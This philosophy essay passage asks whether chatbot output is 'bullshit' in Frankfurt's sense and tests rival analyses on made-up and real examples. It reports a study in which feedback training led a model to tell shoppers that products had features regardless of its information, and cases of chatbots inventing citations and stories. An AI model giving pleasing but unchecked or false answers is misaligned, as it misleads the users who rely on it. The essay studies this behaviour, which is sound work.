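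The apology itself still needs a different treatment. Magnus and colleagues suggest following Easwaran, who extends Frankfurt's idea to speech acts other than assertion. An apology reflects a view of who wronged whom, so someone who apologises without caring whether he did anything wrong could be bullshitting in this wider sense. Magnus and colleagues are equally willing to reserve "bullshit" for Frankfurt's sense and find another insult for empty apologies.

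An empty apology can lack more than concern for the record of wrongs. Magnus and colleagues use a list of twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest apologies, including accepting responsibility and undertaking not to repeat the offence. A man might know what he did wrong and describe it accurately, but his apology would be empty if he had no intention of changing. Zubia Landa's view that a bullshitter is indifferent to his responsibility for what he says fits this case better than any analysis that mentions only truth or evidence. The accounts that Cova and Wyatt give do not fit it at all, since an apology is not normally a contribution to an inquiry.

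Make-believe also works less well for apologies than for assertions. Pretending that a chatbot has asserted something can lead a user to a fact about trains or mammals, but Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending it has apologised only adds to a fantasy about the chatbot. They allow, however, that if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, a user could learn from its apologies how serious an error was. Like a warning light, such an apology would be useful without remorse.

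### If models have beliefs

All these difficulties depend on the assumption that a language model has no attitudes, which some recent work makes less secure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's outputs fit together as if they came from one set of beliefs. Early models' outputs often did not, but highly capable models were coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicted their behaviour well. The study does not settle whether these are really beliefs, and it notes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that they are.

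Williams and Bayne think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues are less confident, and add that a chatbot might have beliefs about the world but lack the beliefs about itself that an apology requires.

*Assertion and Belief* (2026) concerns Moore's paradox in language models. The paradox is that it sounds absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", although both halves could be true. A common explanation is that someone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it. If a model avoided such sentences, the reason might be a similar link between assertion and belief, or that people seldom write them.

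If models do have beliefs, it is harder to show that they produce soft bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could no longer argue that models have no concern for truth because they are mindless. They would have to show that a particular model, which might care about truth, did not care when it wrote a particular answer. Beliefs alone would not make a model a bullshitter either, since a model that believed its own story about John Major's fall would only be mistaken. The table shows what else each process-based account would require, with an example of behaviour that would be evidence for it.

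| Account of bullshitting | What the model would need besides beliefs | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater (soft) | An ability to care about truth that played no part in the answer | It checks facts for some requests but not for this one |
| Frankfurt | A purpose that the answer serves whether or not it is true, and an intention to hide this | Its working text includes a plan to sound well informed |
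| Stokke and Fallis (2017) | An aim of supplying an answer, without concern for what its evidence suggests | It ignores search results that it has just retrieved |
| Stokke and Fallis (2025) | Reasons for writing that would be the same if it believed the opposite | It makes the same claim after documents have changed its mind |
| Moberger | An ability to respond to reasons, and too little care in using it | It withdraws a claim when challenged, then repeats the same fallacy |
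| Cova | More concern for the impression it makes than for its claims, and awareness that the impression is unjustified | Its working text describes a result as inflated, but its report presents the result as a success |

None of this evidence would be conclusive. A model might, for example, ignore its search results because it had misread them. But each kind of evidence could be present for one answer and absent for another, so these accounts would no longer have to treat all of a model's output alike.

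Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that ChatGPT may have one in the sense given by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends attributing to a system whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. They think that a desire to pass for a normal partner in conversation predicts ChatGPT's behaviour well, and a desire to convey the truth predicts it badly. The same reasoning could give a different result for a different model. If a model searches the newspapers for a report of Major's fall, finds nothing and tells the user so, a desire to get the answer right predicts its behaviour rather well.

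Even in 2023, it was doubtful that ChatGPT wanted to pass for a person. In one sentence of a standard apology from that November, which Magnus and colleagues quote, it called itself an AI language model and wrote that it strives to provide accurate information. If ChatGPT had intentions and accuracy was not among them, the remark about accuracy would be a better example of hard bullshit than any attempt to seem human.

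## Substitutes for the speaker's attitude: checks, rewards, functions and people

Philosophers may not settle for a long time whether ChatGPT has intentions. Some have therefore kept Frankfurt's idea that bullshit is a fault in how a text is produced, but replaced the speaker's attitude with something easier to find in a machine or the people around it.

### A missing check

Fisher replaces the speaker's attitude with a built-in verification procedure, which she thinks corresponds to a human's concern for truth. She defines **mindless bullshitting** as issuing content that could be true or false, in response to a fact-seeking prompt, "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction. If a user asks for a comic story about a prime minister and a pond, a model that invents one is not bullshitting, because nobody expects reliable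 information.

In Fisher's own example, in October 2023 ChatGPT told the story of John Major falling into a pond, and in November it denied any record of it. Other users could still get false stories, so Fisher thinks ChatGPT had probably not begun to check its answers in the meantime, though it seemed to her that it had.

The November reply is better, but ChatGPT may have been bullshitting then too. A model can produce "there is no historical record" in the same way as it produces a description of a garden party, if training has made that sentence a probable reply to odd questions about famous people. In that case, ChatGPT consulted no records before describing what they contain. To apply the definition, we need to know how each reply was produced, and a sensible reply is weak evidence that anything was checked.

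Fisher describes two points at which a system could run a check. It could write a draft, compare it with existing online content, and delete or flag anything doubtful before releasing it. Or it could recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to other software. Her example is a plug-in that connected ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates answers from stored data. When a user asked how far apart two cities were, ChatGPT reformulated the question, Wolfram|Alpha calculated the distance from their coordinates, and ChatGPT included the result in its reply. Fisher does not count answering this way as bullshitting.

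In 2024 Fisher described unchecked prediction as the models' default. That is now out of date for the leading chatbots, which often search or run code before replying. They still answer some questions immediately, so on her definition the same model may be bullshitting in one reply and not in the next. To tell which, an investigator would need a record of what the model did each time.

Answers from memory are harder to classify. A woman who says that Paris is the capital of France does not stop to assess the claim, but she is not bullshitting, presumably because she accepted it earlier on decent grounds. The words "having assessed" allow for an earlier assessment like hers. A model's developers may likewise have rewarded correct answers about capitals during training. If that counts as an earlier assessment, many of the model's immediate answers are not bullshit. If it does not, we need another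 reason to say that the woman is not bullshitting. Fisher leaves open whether her definition could also cover people.

Fisher requires only that the process take some account of truth, not that the check be a good one. The output may be false and the sources poor without the output being bullshit, just as a person who states a belief she formed on poor evidence is not bullshitting. Fisher even imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only those it classes as false, which would be something like lying but not bullshitting.

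That makes the charge of bullshitting very easy to escape. A company could add a program that approves any story about a person as long as the person exists. John Major exists, so the story about the pond would pass. Fisher could reply that this program does not assess the story at all, because it would approve the story whether or not Major fell. A check would then count only if it could sometimes reject a claim because the claim was false. But a program that catches one made-up story in a thousand also meets that requirement. If Fisher demanded a particular level of reliability, her definition would come close to that of Briciu, who faults speakers for inadequate evidence. She treats reliability as a separate issue, so users learn little about an answer from hearing that it was not bullshit.

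The definition doesn't require the machine to have attitudes, but it relies on people's purposes in two places. First, a prompt is normally fact-seeking because somebody wants facts. But Fisher was testing ChatGPT, not seeking facts about Major, so it is better to classify prompts by their wording and setting than by what the user wants. Second, the word "assessed" involves a purpose. Plagiarism software compares a text with online sources, much as a fact-checking program does, but it isn't assessing the text for truth, at least partly because somebody set up the comparison to find copying.

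### A reward that leaves out truth

*The Polite Liar*, a preprint from November 2025, opens with a user asking when a package will arrive. A model with no access to shipping records answers that it should take three to five business days. The preprint attributes this answer to training on human preferences, because raters tend to choose the fuller and more confident of two answers. On this account, an assertion is bullshit when the reward for impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, governs it.

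The preprint separates this fault from poor **calibration**, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. A model that gives a probability of 70% to each of fifty trivia answers and gets thirty-five right is perfectly calibrated. But if it states all fifty answers flatly, a reader who trusts its wording will be wrong about fifteen of them. Accurate internal estimates may therefore have no effect on what the reader sees, which is a good reason not to treat them as a substitute for concern with truth.

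The claim that truth plays no part in the reward is too strong. A rater who knows that Paris is the capital of France will probably mark down an answer that names Lyon. The preprint itself mentions that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles. When developers reward only programs that pass an automatic test, a program that looks convincing but fails gets no reward. The reward may therefore depend on accuracy for sums but not for delivery dates, so the criterion should be applied to kinds of answer rather than whole models.

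Even when the reward does not depend on accuracy, other influences may still favor accurate answers. Suppose a museum pays its guides entirely according to visitors' ratings, and the visitors cannot tell good history from bad. A guide who reads up on every painting anyway is not bullshitting. A mindless model has no conscience to counteract the reward, but its earlier training on human writing makes a true sentence more probable wherever most writers got the matter right.

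This substitute relies least on attitudes. An auditor could test whether false answers were rewarded as much as true ones without asking what the model or anyone else cared about. But the verdict then depends on how the model was trained. Suppose two companies arrived at the same settings, one by rewarding impressive answers and the other by rewarding accurate ones. Their models would behave identically, yet only the first would produce bullshit. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's comparison with a perfect counterfeit may not mind this. The preprint also assumes that models make assertions, which is disputed, though it could use Fisher's phrase about issuing content instead.

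### Changing the evidence instead of the belief

Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test asks whether a speaker would say the same thing for the same reasons if she believed the opposite. To apply it to something that may have no beliefs, we can vary the evidence instead. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot to describe a phone, and the software gives the model a product record. An experimenter changes one entry in the record and nothing else. The model's statement is not guided by its evidence if both of these conditionals hold:

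- if the record listed 5G, the model would state that the phone has 5G;
- if the record ruled out 5G, the model would still state that the phone has it.

This version leaves out the speaker's reasons, so it can't distinguish Louise from Jerry. Both would say the same thing whatever they believed, but a real dinner with his mother would have been enough to make Jerry mention it, whereas Louise mentions the rain only to sell an umbrella. A second change can show the same difference in a machine. Suppose the shop has also instructed the model to sell as many phones as possible, and the experimenter removes that instruction. The table shows when two imaginary models would say that the phone has 5G.

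| Sales instruction | Product record | Model resembling Jerry | Model resembling Louise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Lists 5G | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Rules out 5G | Yes | Yes |
| Removed | Lists 5G | Yes | No |
| Removed | Rules out 5G | No | No |

With the sales instruction in place, both models mislead customers about phones without 5G. When a phone does have 5G, the first model says so from the record alone, but the second says so only when given the sales instruction. The experiment thus tests for causes instead of reasons, so nobody has to decide whether a model acts for reasons.

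*Machine Bullshit* reports a real experiment of a similar kind. Its researchers used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant could see information about the products and the customer could see only the prices. They took the cheapest of three products and made three versions of each scenario, in which the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They then compared models before and after further training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model that Meta released in 2024:

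| Information about the feature | Model stated that the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures allow a rough application of the rewritten test. Before the training, the model made the same positive statement in both the "present" and "absent" versions of at most 11.8% of scenarios. Afterwards it did so in at least 65.7%, because 97.8% and 67.9% add up to 165.7%, and the two groups of scenarios must overlap by at least the excess over 100%. The model was still somewhat sensitive to the information, since it made the statement about 30 percentage points more often when it was true.

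The researchers also compared the models' statements with an internal estimate. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability, *p*, that it assigned to the feature being present. They coded the model's statement to the customer as *y*, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Their **Bullshit Index** is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many cases. An index near 0 means that the statements follow the estimates or systematically reverse them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The further training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, rather than confused about them.

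The index describes a collection of answers, so it cannot show whether any particular answer is bullshit. It is also undefined for a model that always answers yes, because a correlation requires both quantities to vary. A sales assistant that says yes regardless of the facts therefore gets no score, and neither does an honest one that is asked only about features its products have. Removing a feature from the product record would distinguish them, because only the honest assistant would then answer no when asked about it.

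*Machine Bullshit* treats models as agents with an "effective belief" (how they internally represent reality) and an "effective intent" (the outcomes they prioritise). The measurements do not depend on these attributions, because the probability they use comes from the model's response to a separate question. A sceptic can therefore accept the results as showing only that the model's sales claims stopped matching its answers to such questions.

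Testing against the evidence and testing against the internal estimate can give different results. If a model misreads the product record, its statement may stay the same when the record changes and still agree with its estimate. This looks like an honest mistake, so the internal test handles the case better. Neither test requires attitudes, but both are too broad. A station departure board that has jammed on "On time" shows those words whatever the trains are doing, and passengers look at it for facts, but they would call it broken rather than accuse it of bullshitting.

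### What the machine is for

We call the board broken because its function is to show when trains will leave. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that ChatGPT's function is to produce convincing text, and that it is therefore working as it should when it invents an article. On this view, the story about the pond was also a success. They compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, which can give something a function, and so perhaps a goal, even if nobody thinks it has a mind like ours.

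Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth and compares a model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a model that continues "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" with the most probable word completes a true sentence. The comparison shows why describing how something works does not settle what it is for. A compass is for navigation even though nothing in it represents a destination, and a program that predicts words may likewise be for answering questions.

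A reader commented below the article that the magnetic and geographic poles are in different places, and that a compass becomes more erratic near the geographic one. This fits the comparison fairly well, since predicting words is also a poor guide to truth on subjects where little has been written. An explorer who relied on a compass near the pole would get lost, even though compasses are generally a useful guide to north.

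Theories of artefact function differ on what determines an artefact's function. On one kind of theory, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because its maker intended it for that. On another, its function is whatever effect explains why people keep making corkscrews. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's "proper function" is the best-known attempt to explain function by history. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses her term but bases a model's function on what its designers intended, and holds that they designed ChatGPT to produce true sentences relevant to users' queries. If so, ChatGPT malfunctioned when it produced the story about the pond, like the jammed board.

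A theory based on history gives a more mixed result. Early training preserved settings that predicted human writing, and later training preserved those that produced answers raters liked or that passed automatic checks. Customers then kept paying for models partly because the answers were useful, and false answers often would not have been. Accuracy and pleasing the user are therefore both among the effects that explain why companies keep making these models. The claim that developers built models *only* to sound right is false on either theory.

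An artefact with several functions can perform one and fail at another, as a model does when it gives a pleasing but false answer. A defender of the functional approach could say that an answer is bullshit when the function of pleasing the user displaces that of informing her. This would resemble Johnson's requirement that a competing interest override the interest in truth, except that the model need not have any interests. It would also distinguish the invented story from the jammed board, because the board isn't designed to please anyone.

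Routledge also argues that Frankfurt's concept needs an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether his lines are true, but he is not bullshitting. This example can be explained without motives, however, because nobody has asked the actor for information, whereas the story about Major came in reply to a request for it. Fisher's clause about fact-seeking prompts excludes the rehearsal as well as a motive requirement does.

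We can evaluate a machine by its function without assuming it has a mind, but the explanation still involves people's attitudes. If function depends on design, the relevant attitudes are the designers'. If it depends on history, much of the selection was based on the preferences of raters and customers.

### The people behind the text

It may be simpler to ask directly about the people who make and use the model. *Machine Bullshit* reports that Bergstrom and Ogbunu define a model's bullshit by its designers' intent, because they deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that ChatGPT's creators and users are agents even if ChatGPT is not. They think somebody in the process is trying to deceive readers about what kind of enterprise produced the text.

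Sometimes one person's attitude is clearly enough for a case to count as bullshitting. Suppose a newspaper editor has a simple program assemble horoscopes from stock phrases and prints them as an astrologer's work. She does not care whether they are true, and she hides this from her readers. She is bullshitting on Frankfurt's account, whether or not the program is.

A chatbot's designers are further removed from its sentences. Nobody at OpenAI saw the story about Major before Fisher did, so probably nobody there had an attitude to it. The designers did have attitudes to how often ChatGPT's answers would be true. Wyatt quotes OpenAI as saying that it is working hard to make its systems more reliable. A company can want that and still accept a certain rate of error, as the publisher of a railway timetable does. The designers would resemble the editor if they knowingly put keeping customers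 ahead of giving correct answers, and concealed this. Internal documents might show that they did, but only as a general policy, not as indifference to one sentence.

The business that deploys a model may be more closely connected to the text it produces than the developer is. A shop might install a chatbot to reduce telephone calls, tell customers that it can answer questions about refunds, and never test whether the answers match the shop's rules. The shop offers those answers on its own behalf, so its indifference could make them bullshit even if the developer had worked hard on accuracy. Another shop might test the same model thoroughly and publish an identical sentence that is not bullshit. A process-based account can treat the two sentences differently, just as it can when two people say the same words but only one is sincere.

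Hicks, Humphries and Slater also call the person who uses ChatGPT a bullshitter. They argue that a student who cared about accuracy would not write an essay with a program known for inventing sources. But a student might use it and then check every source, and Wyatt used Claude's report to find real mistakes in his paper. Not every user who is caught with invented sources fits the description either. In 2023 a lawyer was embarrassed to discover that most of the cases ChatGPT had supplied for his brief did not exist. He was careless, but his embarrassment suggests that he had believed they were real.

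Other users fit better. Stephen J, a reader commenting on *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, wrote that there is a huge demand for bullshit answers, as anyone who has reported upwards from middle management knows. A manager who needs a four-page report by Friday, and submits whatever the chatbot produces without caring whether it is true, is using the program to bullshit her superiors. Her attitude explains what is wrong with the report even if every sentence in it is true.

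No such person appears in Fisher's exchange. She was the only reader of the October story when ChatGPT produced it, and she was not trying to pass it off on anybody. OpenAI designed and deployed the system, but its staff had probably never considered whether Major fell into a pond. If only people's attitudes can make a text bullshit, then either the company's general policy is enough to make the story bullshit, or the story was not bullshit when she read it.

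In his 2002 reply to Cohen, Frankfurt writes that repeated bullshit is still bullshit if it originated with someone unconcerned with its truth, even if the person repeating it is not to blame. This rule works for a rumour, which somebody must have started. Hicks, Humphries and Slater recognise that a chatbot is a harder case, because unlike a pen it composes sentences that its user did not choose. When a model composes a sentence that no person has ever written, there may be nobody at its origin whose concern for truth we could examine.

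## The same machine-written passages judged by each analysis

Only some analyses of bullshit can be used to judge a machine-written sentence if no person's concern for truth lies behind it. Five passages show where the analyses differ. The first four are made up, each with one fault, and the last is real.

- *The goldfish reply.* A user asks whether goldfish can remember anything for more than a few seconds, and wants a source. The model answers: "Yes. Goldfish can remember a sound for months. Harlan and Osei showed this in 'Auditory Recall in Goldfish' (2016)." Suppose that goldfish can do this, but that nobody ever wrote the article.
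- *The pushchair reply.* A customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the manufacturer has ever recalled a certain pushchair. It answers: "Every pushchair of this model passes forty safety tests before it leaves the factory." This is true, but the manufacturer recalled the pushchair last year.
- *The sentence about silence.* A user asks what silence is, and the model answers: "Silence is the shape that time takes when it remembers itself." Nobody can say what would be different if silence were *not* that shape.
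- *The coffee summary.* A user pastes in a study which found that office workers who sit further from the coffee machine take longer to fetch coffee. The model writes: "The study demonstrates that spatial configuration shapes how employees allocate their time."
- *The proof.* As Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), Anthropic posted a five-page paper on December 2, signed by its model Claude, that settles this problem.

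The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space, in this case an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator of this kind that does not. According to the same report, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

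The table assumes that the models have no attitudes and that their sentences have their ordinary meanings. For the goldfish reply, the verdicts apply only to the sentence that cites the article. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines the activity of bullshitting, as do Stokke and Fallis, so in their rows "bullshit" means what that activity produces. "Stated" marks a verdict that the holder of the analysis has given for the same kind of text. The other verdicts are derived from the definitions.

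| Analysis | Goldfish reply | Pushchair reply | Sentence about silence | Coffee summary | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes |
| Soft bullshit | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit |
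| Stokke and Fallis (2017) | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes |
| Briciu | Depends on whether the model could and should have checked | Not bullshit (stated) | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Cohen | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
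| Cova | Bullshit | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit (stated) | Bullshit (stated) | Not bullshit |
| Wyatt | Bullshit (stated) | Depends on the customer's aims | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Fisher | Depends on whether anything checked it | Depends on whether anything checked it | Not bullshit | Depends on whether anything checked it | Depends on whose checks count |

The philosophers stated their verdicts on examples very similar to these passages. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call everything ChatGPT writes bullshit, Wyatt judged an invented reading list, and Cova judged evasive answers, randomly assembled sentences and an inflated CV.

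The entry "cannot apply" is more cautious than the definitions require. Frankfurt's conditions are necessary, so a producer that meets none of them is not bullshitting. Routledge draws this conclusion about chatbots, arguing that the concept collapses without an ulterior motive. But entering "not bullshit" for both the invented article and the proof would suggest that someone had examined and cleared them, when the definitions exclude both because of what produced them.

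### The invented article

Cohen's criterion does not classify the citation of the invented article as bullshit, because the sentence is clear. Cova and Wyatt do, but only because somebody can search for the article and fail to find it.

Wyatt's verdict also depends on whether we judge the whole reply or each sentence. The user wanted a source, and the last sentence does not help her find one. But the reply as a whole furthers one of her aims, because it correctly tells her that goldfish remember things for months. If we judged whole replies, a model could add ten invented references to one useful sentence and none of it would be bullshit. The definition therefore needs to apply to each sentence, or to some other unit that Wyatt would have to specify.

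Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they know nothing about. A model with no search tool is in a similar position when a user demands a source. It could not have looked for one, but it could have said it had none, so Briciu could still find fault with the answer. Fisher would call this bullshitting if nothing assessed the citation before the user saw it.

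Now suppose that the model did search, found a real article by Harlan and Osei, and garbled its title and date. The user might receive the same sentence. Fisher would no longer call it bullshitting if the search was an attempt to get the citation right, and Briciu would ask how carefully the model had handled what it found. This is an advantage of their accounts, because ordinary speakers distinguish a garbled reference from a made-up one. By Wyatt's definition, the garbled reference is still bullshit unless it helps the user find the real article.

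### The evasive reply

Carson has no row because he gives no definition, but his challenge to Frankfurt explains why the pushchair reply causes so much disagreement. Suppose a shop assistant who knows about the recall gives the same reply. Like Carson's politician, she has made sure that her statement is true, so she falls outside Frankfurt's definition, but she meets Stokke and Fallis's because she offers the forty tests in place of an answer. On Cova's analysis, her reply is bullshit whatever she cares about, because it seems to address the customer's question but turns out to be irrelevant to it.

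If a chatbot writes the reply, the assistant's knowledge and motive are no longer part of the case. The shop may have instructed the model never to mention recalls, in which case the manager is the one evading the question. Or the model may have treated the question as a general one about safety. Frankfurt observes that talk "not to the purpose" includes digressions and innocent irrelevancies, which are not always bull. Cova can agree that perhaps nobody was bullshitting, but his account still counts the reply as bullshit. It would not count "I can't discuss recalls" as bullshit, because that does not look like an answer even at first sight.

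Briciu puts evasive replies in a different category of misleading speech. In another of Carson's cases, an administrator at a university that is intolerant of atheists asks a professor whether a colleague is an atheist. The professor knows that he is but, to protect him, replies that as a boy the colleague always went to church and loved singing Christmas carols, which the professor knows to be false. Carson calls this an evasive bullshit answer. Briciu replies that the professor is lying about the carols and also misleading the administrator by implying that the colleague is not an atheist.

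The professor is not careless about the evidence, since he knows the truth on both points. The chatbot, however, may never have checked the recall records, and a customer could reasonably take its reply to suggest that there was no recall. Briciu's definition also covers what a speaker implies, so the reply would be bullshit if the model did not check the records but could and should have. His stated verdict is therefore a better fit for evaders who know the answer than for those who have not tried to find out.

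On Wyatt's analysis, the result depends on what the customer is trying to learn. If she only wants to know about a recall, the reply does not help her. But she probably asks because she wants a safe pushchair, and Wyatt allows an inquiry to have subsidiary aims. Forty safety tests are some evidence of safety, so the reply furthers one of her aims, although it leaves out the fact she most needs.

### The empty sentence and the inflated one

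Neither Briciu's definition nor Fisher's covers the sentence about silence, though many readers would call it the most obvious bullshit of the five. Both definitions concern claims that somebody could support or check, and this sentence makes no such claim. Briciu thinks that what Cohen calls bullshit is simply nonsense, and he does not present his own account as exhaustive. If a reader did find a definite claim in the sentence, both accounts would apply, and their verdicts would depend on what evidence anyone had for it.

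Everything in the coffee summary, by contrast, is checkable and correct, so a check for truth would find nothing false. Cohen would not call it bullshit either, because it recognisably means "people who sit further away take longer to fetch coffee". If the model compared the summary with the study, Fisher would not count it as bullshitting, however grand the wording.

The summary is bullshit only on Cova's account and the soft account. It fits Cova's because it seems to report a discovery about how offices work, but on inspection its claim is only that longer walks take longer. It is not bullshit on Wyatt's definition, because the user learns something about the study. This is awkward for Wyatt, since he calls the French waiter's grand description of sardines bullshit. The diner is in much the same position as the user, because both learn a little and are led to expect much more.

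### The proof

Only the soft account condemns the proof. If the model has no attitudes, it had no concern to convey the truth, and its paper is bullshit however many proof checkers accept it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could avoid this verdict if the model has intentions. To call the proof bullshit, they would then have to show that the model aimed to be convincing and not to be correct, which would be difficult if its developers had rewarded it for valid proofs. But the model would then escape the charge only because it had a mind, and the supposed advantage of soft bullshit was that nobody had to settle whether it has one.

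Frankfurt's comparison with a counterfeit also works badly for mathematics. An exact copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because a note is genuine only if the right authority printed it. But a proof is genuine if each step follows from what comes before, whoever or whatever wrote it. The paper also contains the evidence for its own conclusion, so Briciu has no reason to ask what else the model should have consulted.

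The result is a problem for the literal version of Cohen's negation test, as the number of trees in Norway was. To someone who has never studied Hilbert spaces, "every such operator has an invariant subspace" is as plausible as its negation. The repaired test has an exact answer, because if the result were false, the operator the paper constructs would have to map some suitable subspace into itself. The formal version also clarifies the result about as thoroughly as any text could be clarified.

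### One sentence with two histories

The five passages differ in both wording and origin. To isolate the effect of origin, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town's museum is open on Mondays, and it correctly replies, "The museum is closed on Mondays." In one version, the model writes this at once because descriptions of small museums often contain such a sentence. In the other, it first reads the opening hours on the museum's website. All the verdicts below are derived.

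| Analysis | Written without a check | Written after reading the website |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes |
| Soft bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Stokke and Fallis (2017) | Cannot apply without attitudes | Cannot apply without attitudes |
| Briciu | Bullshit, if the model could and should have looked | Not bullshit |
| Cohen | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
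| Cova | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Wyatt | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Fisher | Bullshit | Not bullshit |

Only Briciu's and Fisher's verdicts change when the model looks something up. Frankfurt's stays the same, although he puts more weight than anyone on how a statement came about. Looking something up is only a sign that a person cares about the truth, and a model with no attitudes doesn't gain any by visiting a website. The soft account gives the same verdict in both cases for the same reason.

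The accounts based on the text must give the same verdict on both histories, because the sentence, the museum's hours and the traveller's question are the same in both. Cova's example of John and the television documentaries reverses this setup, since John takes the same care each time and only the claim differs. Cova also suggests that people are drawn to explanations in terms of indifference because, when a claim is obviously false or empty, it is more charitable to suppose that its author did not care than that he was stupid. The museum sentence has no fault that would prompt this inference, even when the model has guessed.

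Cohen argues that critics should attack the product rather than the process, because they can see only the product. This is good advice about a person who answers from memory, but a model's search can leave a record, so an investigator may be able to establish that the model opened the website. The record would not show whether the website affected the answer. If the model would have written "closed on Mondays" whatever hours the page listed, reading the page did not improve on the guess. The investigator could test this by changing the hours on a copy of the page and asking again, much as an experimenter could alter a shop's product record.

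The proof has a similar history. Suppose the model's first version had the same wording as the paper Anthropic posted. If the model tested each step as it worked, Fisher would not call either version bullshitting. If the model tested nothing, and the researchers and their proof-checking software did all the assessing afterwards, the first version would be bullshitting. The posted paper would not be, as long as the assessment came before Anthropic released it and we count the researchers and their software as part of what issued it. If we count only the model, both versions must get the same verdict.

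The setting of a statement can matter as much as its history. Briciu discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a teacher who believes on faith that God created the species but admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. Stokke holds that Stella is not bullshitting if she states this belief when someone asks for her view in private. Briciu answers that the same words would be bullshit in a biology seminar, or in court if she were giving her opinion on what biology classes should teach, because there she would be claiming knowledge. In private she may only be affirming her faith. Similarly, if a language teacher asks a chatbot for an example of the word "closed" and it offers the sentence about the museum, it has nothing to check, because the sentence isn't about a real museum.

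### What each verdict depends on

The accounts differ in how much an investigator has to find out. For Cohen, reading the text and trying to put it more clearly is usually enough, but this does not reveal an invented article. For Cova and Wyatt, the investigator also has to look up the facts. Briciu and Fisher require some knowledge of what the system did before it answered, while Frankfurt, like Stokke and Fallis, requires knowledge of a mind. The soft account requires no investigation once we assume that the model has no mind, but for the same reason it gives the same verdict on the proof and the invented article.

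Cova's verdicts on the five passages probably match most people's. This supports his analysis less than it seems to, because each of the made-up passages has a fault he already lists. His analysis would do less well with the neighbour's miscopied telephone number, which was an honest mistake.

He also finds nothing wrong with the unchecked sentence about the museum. Briciu and Fisher would object to it even though it is true. Their objection is useful because a traveller who got answers written this way about ten museums would sooner or later stay away from one that was open.

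## Whether the word should blame a speaker or warn about a text

A traveller who misses a museum because a chatbot guessed its opening hours might call the answer bullshit to blame someone for misleading her, or to warn other travellers not to rely on such answers. She can blame someone only if someone is at fault, but her warning just has to be accurate. Philosophers who disagree about what bullshit is sometimes also want the word for different purposes, and a definition that suits one purpose can be poor for the other.

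### An offence against truth

Frankfurt wants to explain what is wrong with bullshitting, which he considers a greater enemy of truth than lying. As Easwaran explains the argument, a liar must respect the role of truth to oppose it, while a bullshitter can ignore it. Routledge calls Frankfurt's project moral. He reads Frankfurt as holding that healthy social institutions depend on respect for truth, and that bullshitters threaten that respect by acting on some other motive.

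This complaint combines a wrong with a harm. If a chatbot has no attitudes, it can't wrong anyone by disrespecting the truth, but it might still cause the harm, because people who read unchecked answers all day may stop asking whether what they read is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on the harm when they argue that even soft bullshit has the effects Frankfurt feared.

The harm bullshit does probably depends on how much of it there is. Easwaran cites Erik Olsson, who used formal models to argue that a society can tolerate some bullshit without losing its connection to the truth, but that a high enough level would cause fundamental problems. Chatbots make unchecked text very easy to produce, so the level could rise a lot. That is a good reason to warn people, and perhaps to blame the companies, but not to blame the software.

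### Courtesy, strategy and good evidence

Cohen wants to fight academic bullshit, in his sense of text that nobody can make clear, without accusing innocent people. He believes that many of its producers do aim at obscurity or lack concern for truth, but he recommends criticising the visible product instead of the hidden process, for reasons of "courtesy, strategy, and good evidence". He does not spell these reasons out, but they are easy to reconstruct for a human author. It is rude to call an honest philosopher a fraud. It is also bad tactics, because his friends can then defend his sincerity without defending his book. The book is also better evidence, because critics can read it but cannot observe what he was thinking when he wrote it.

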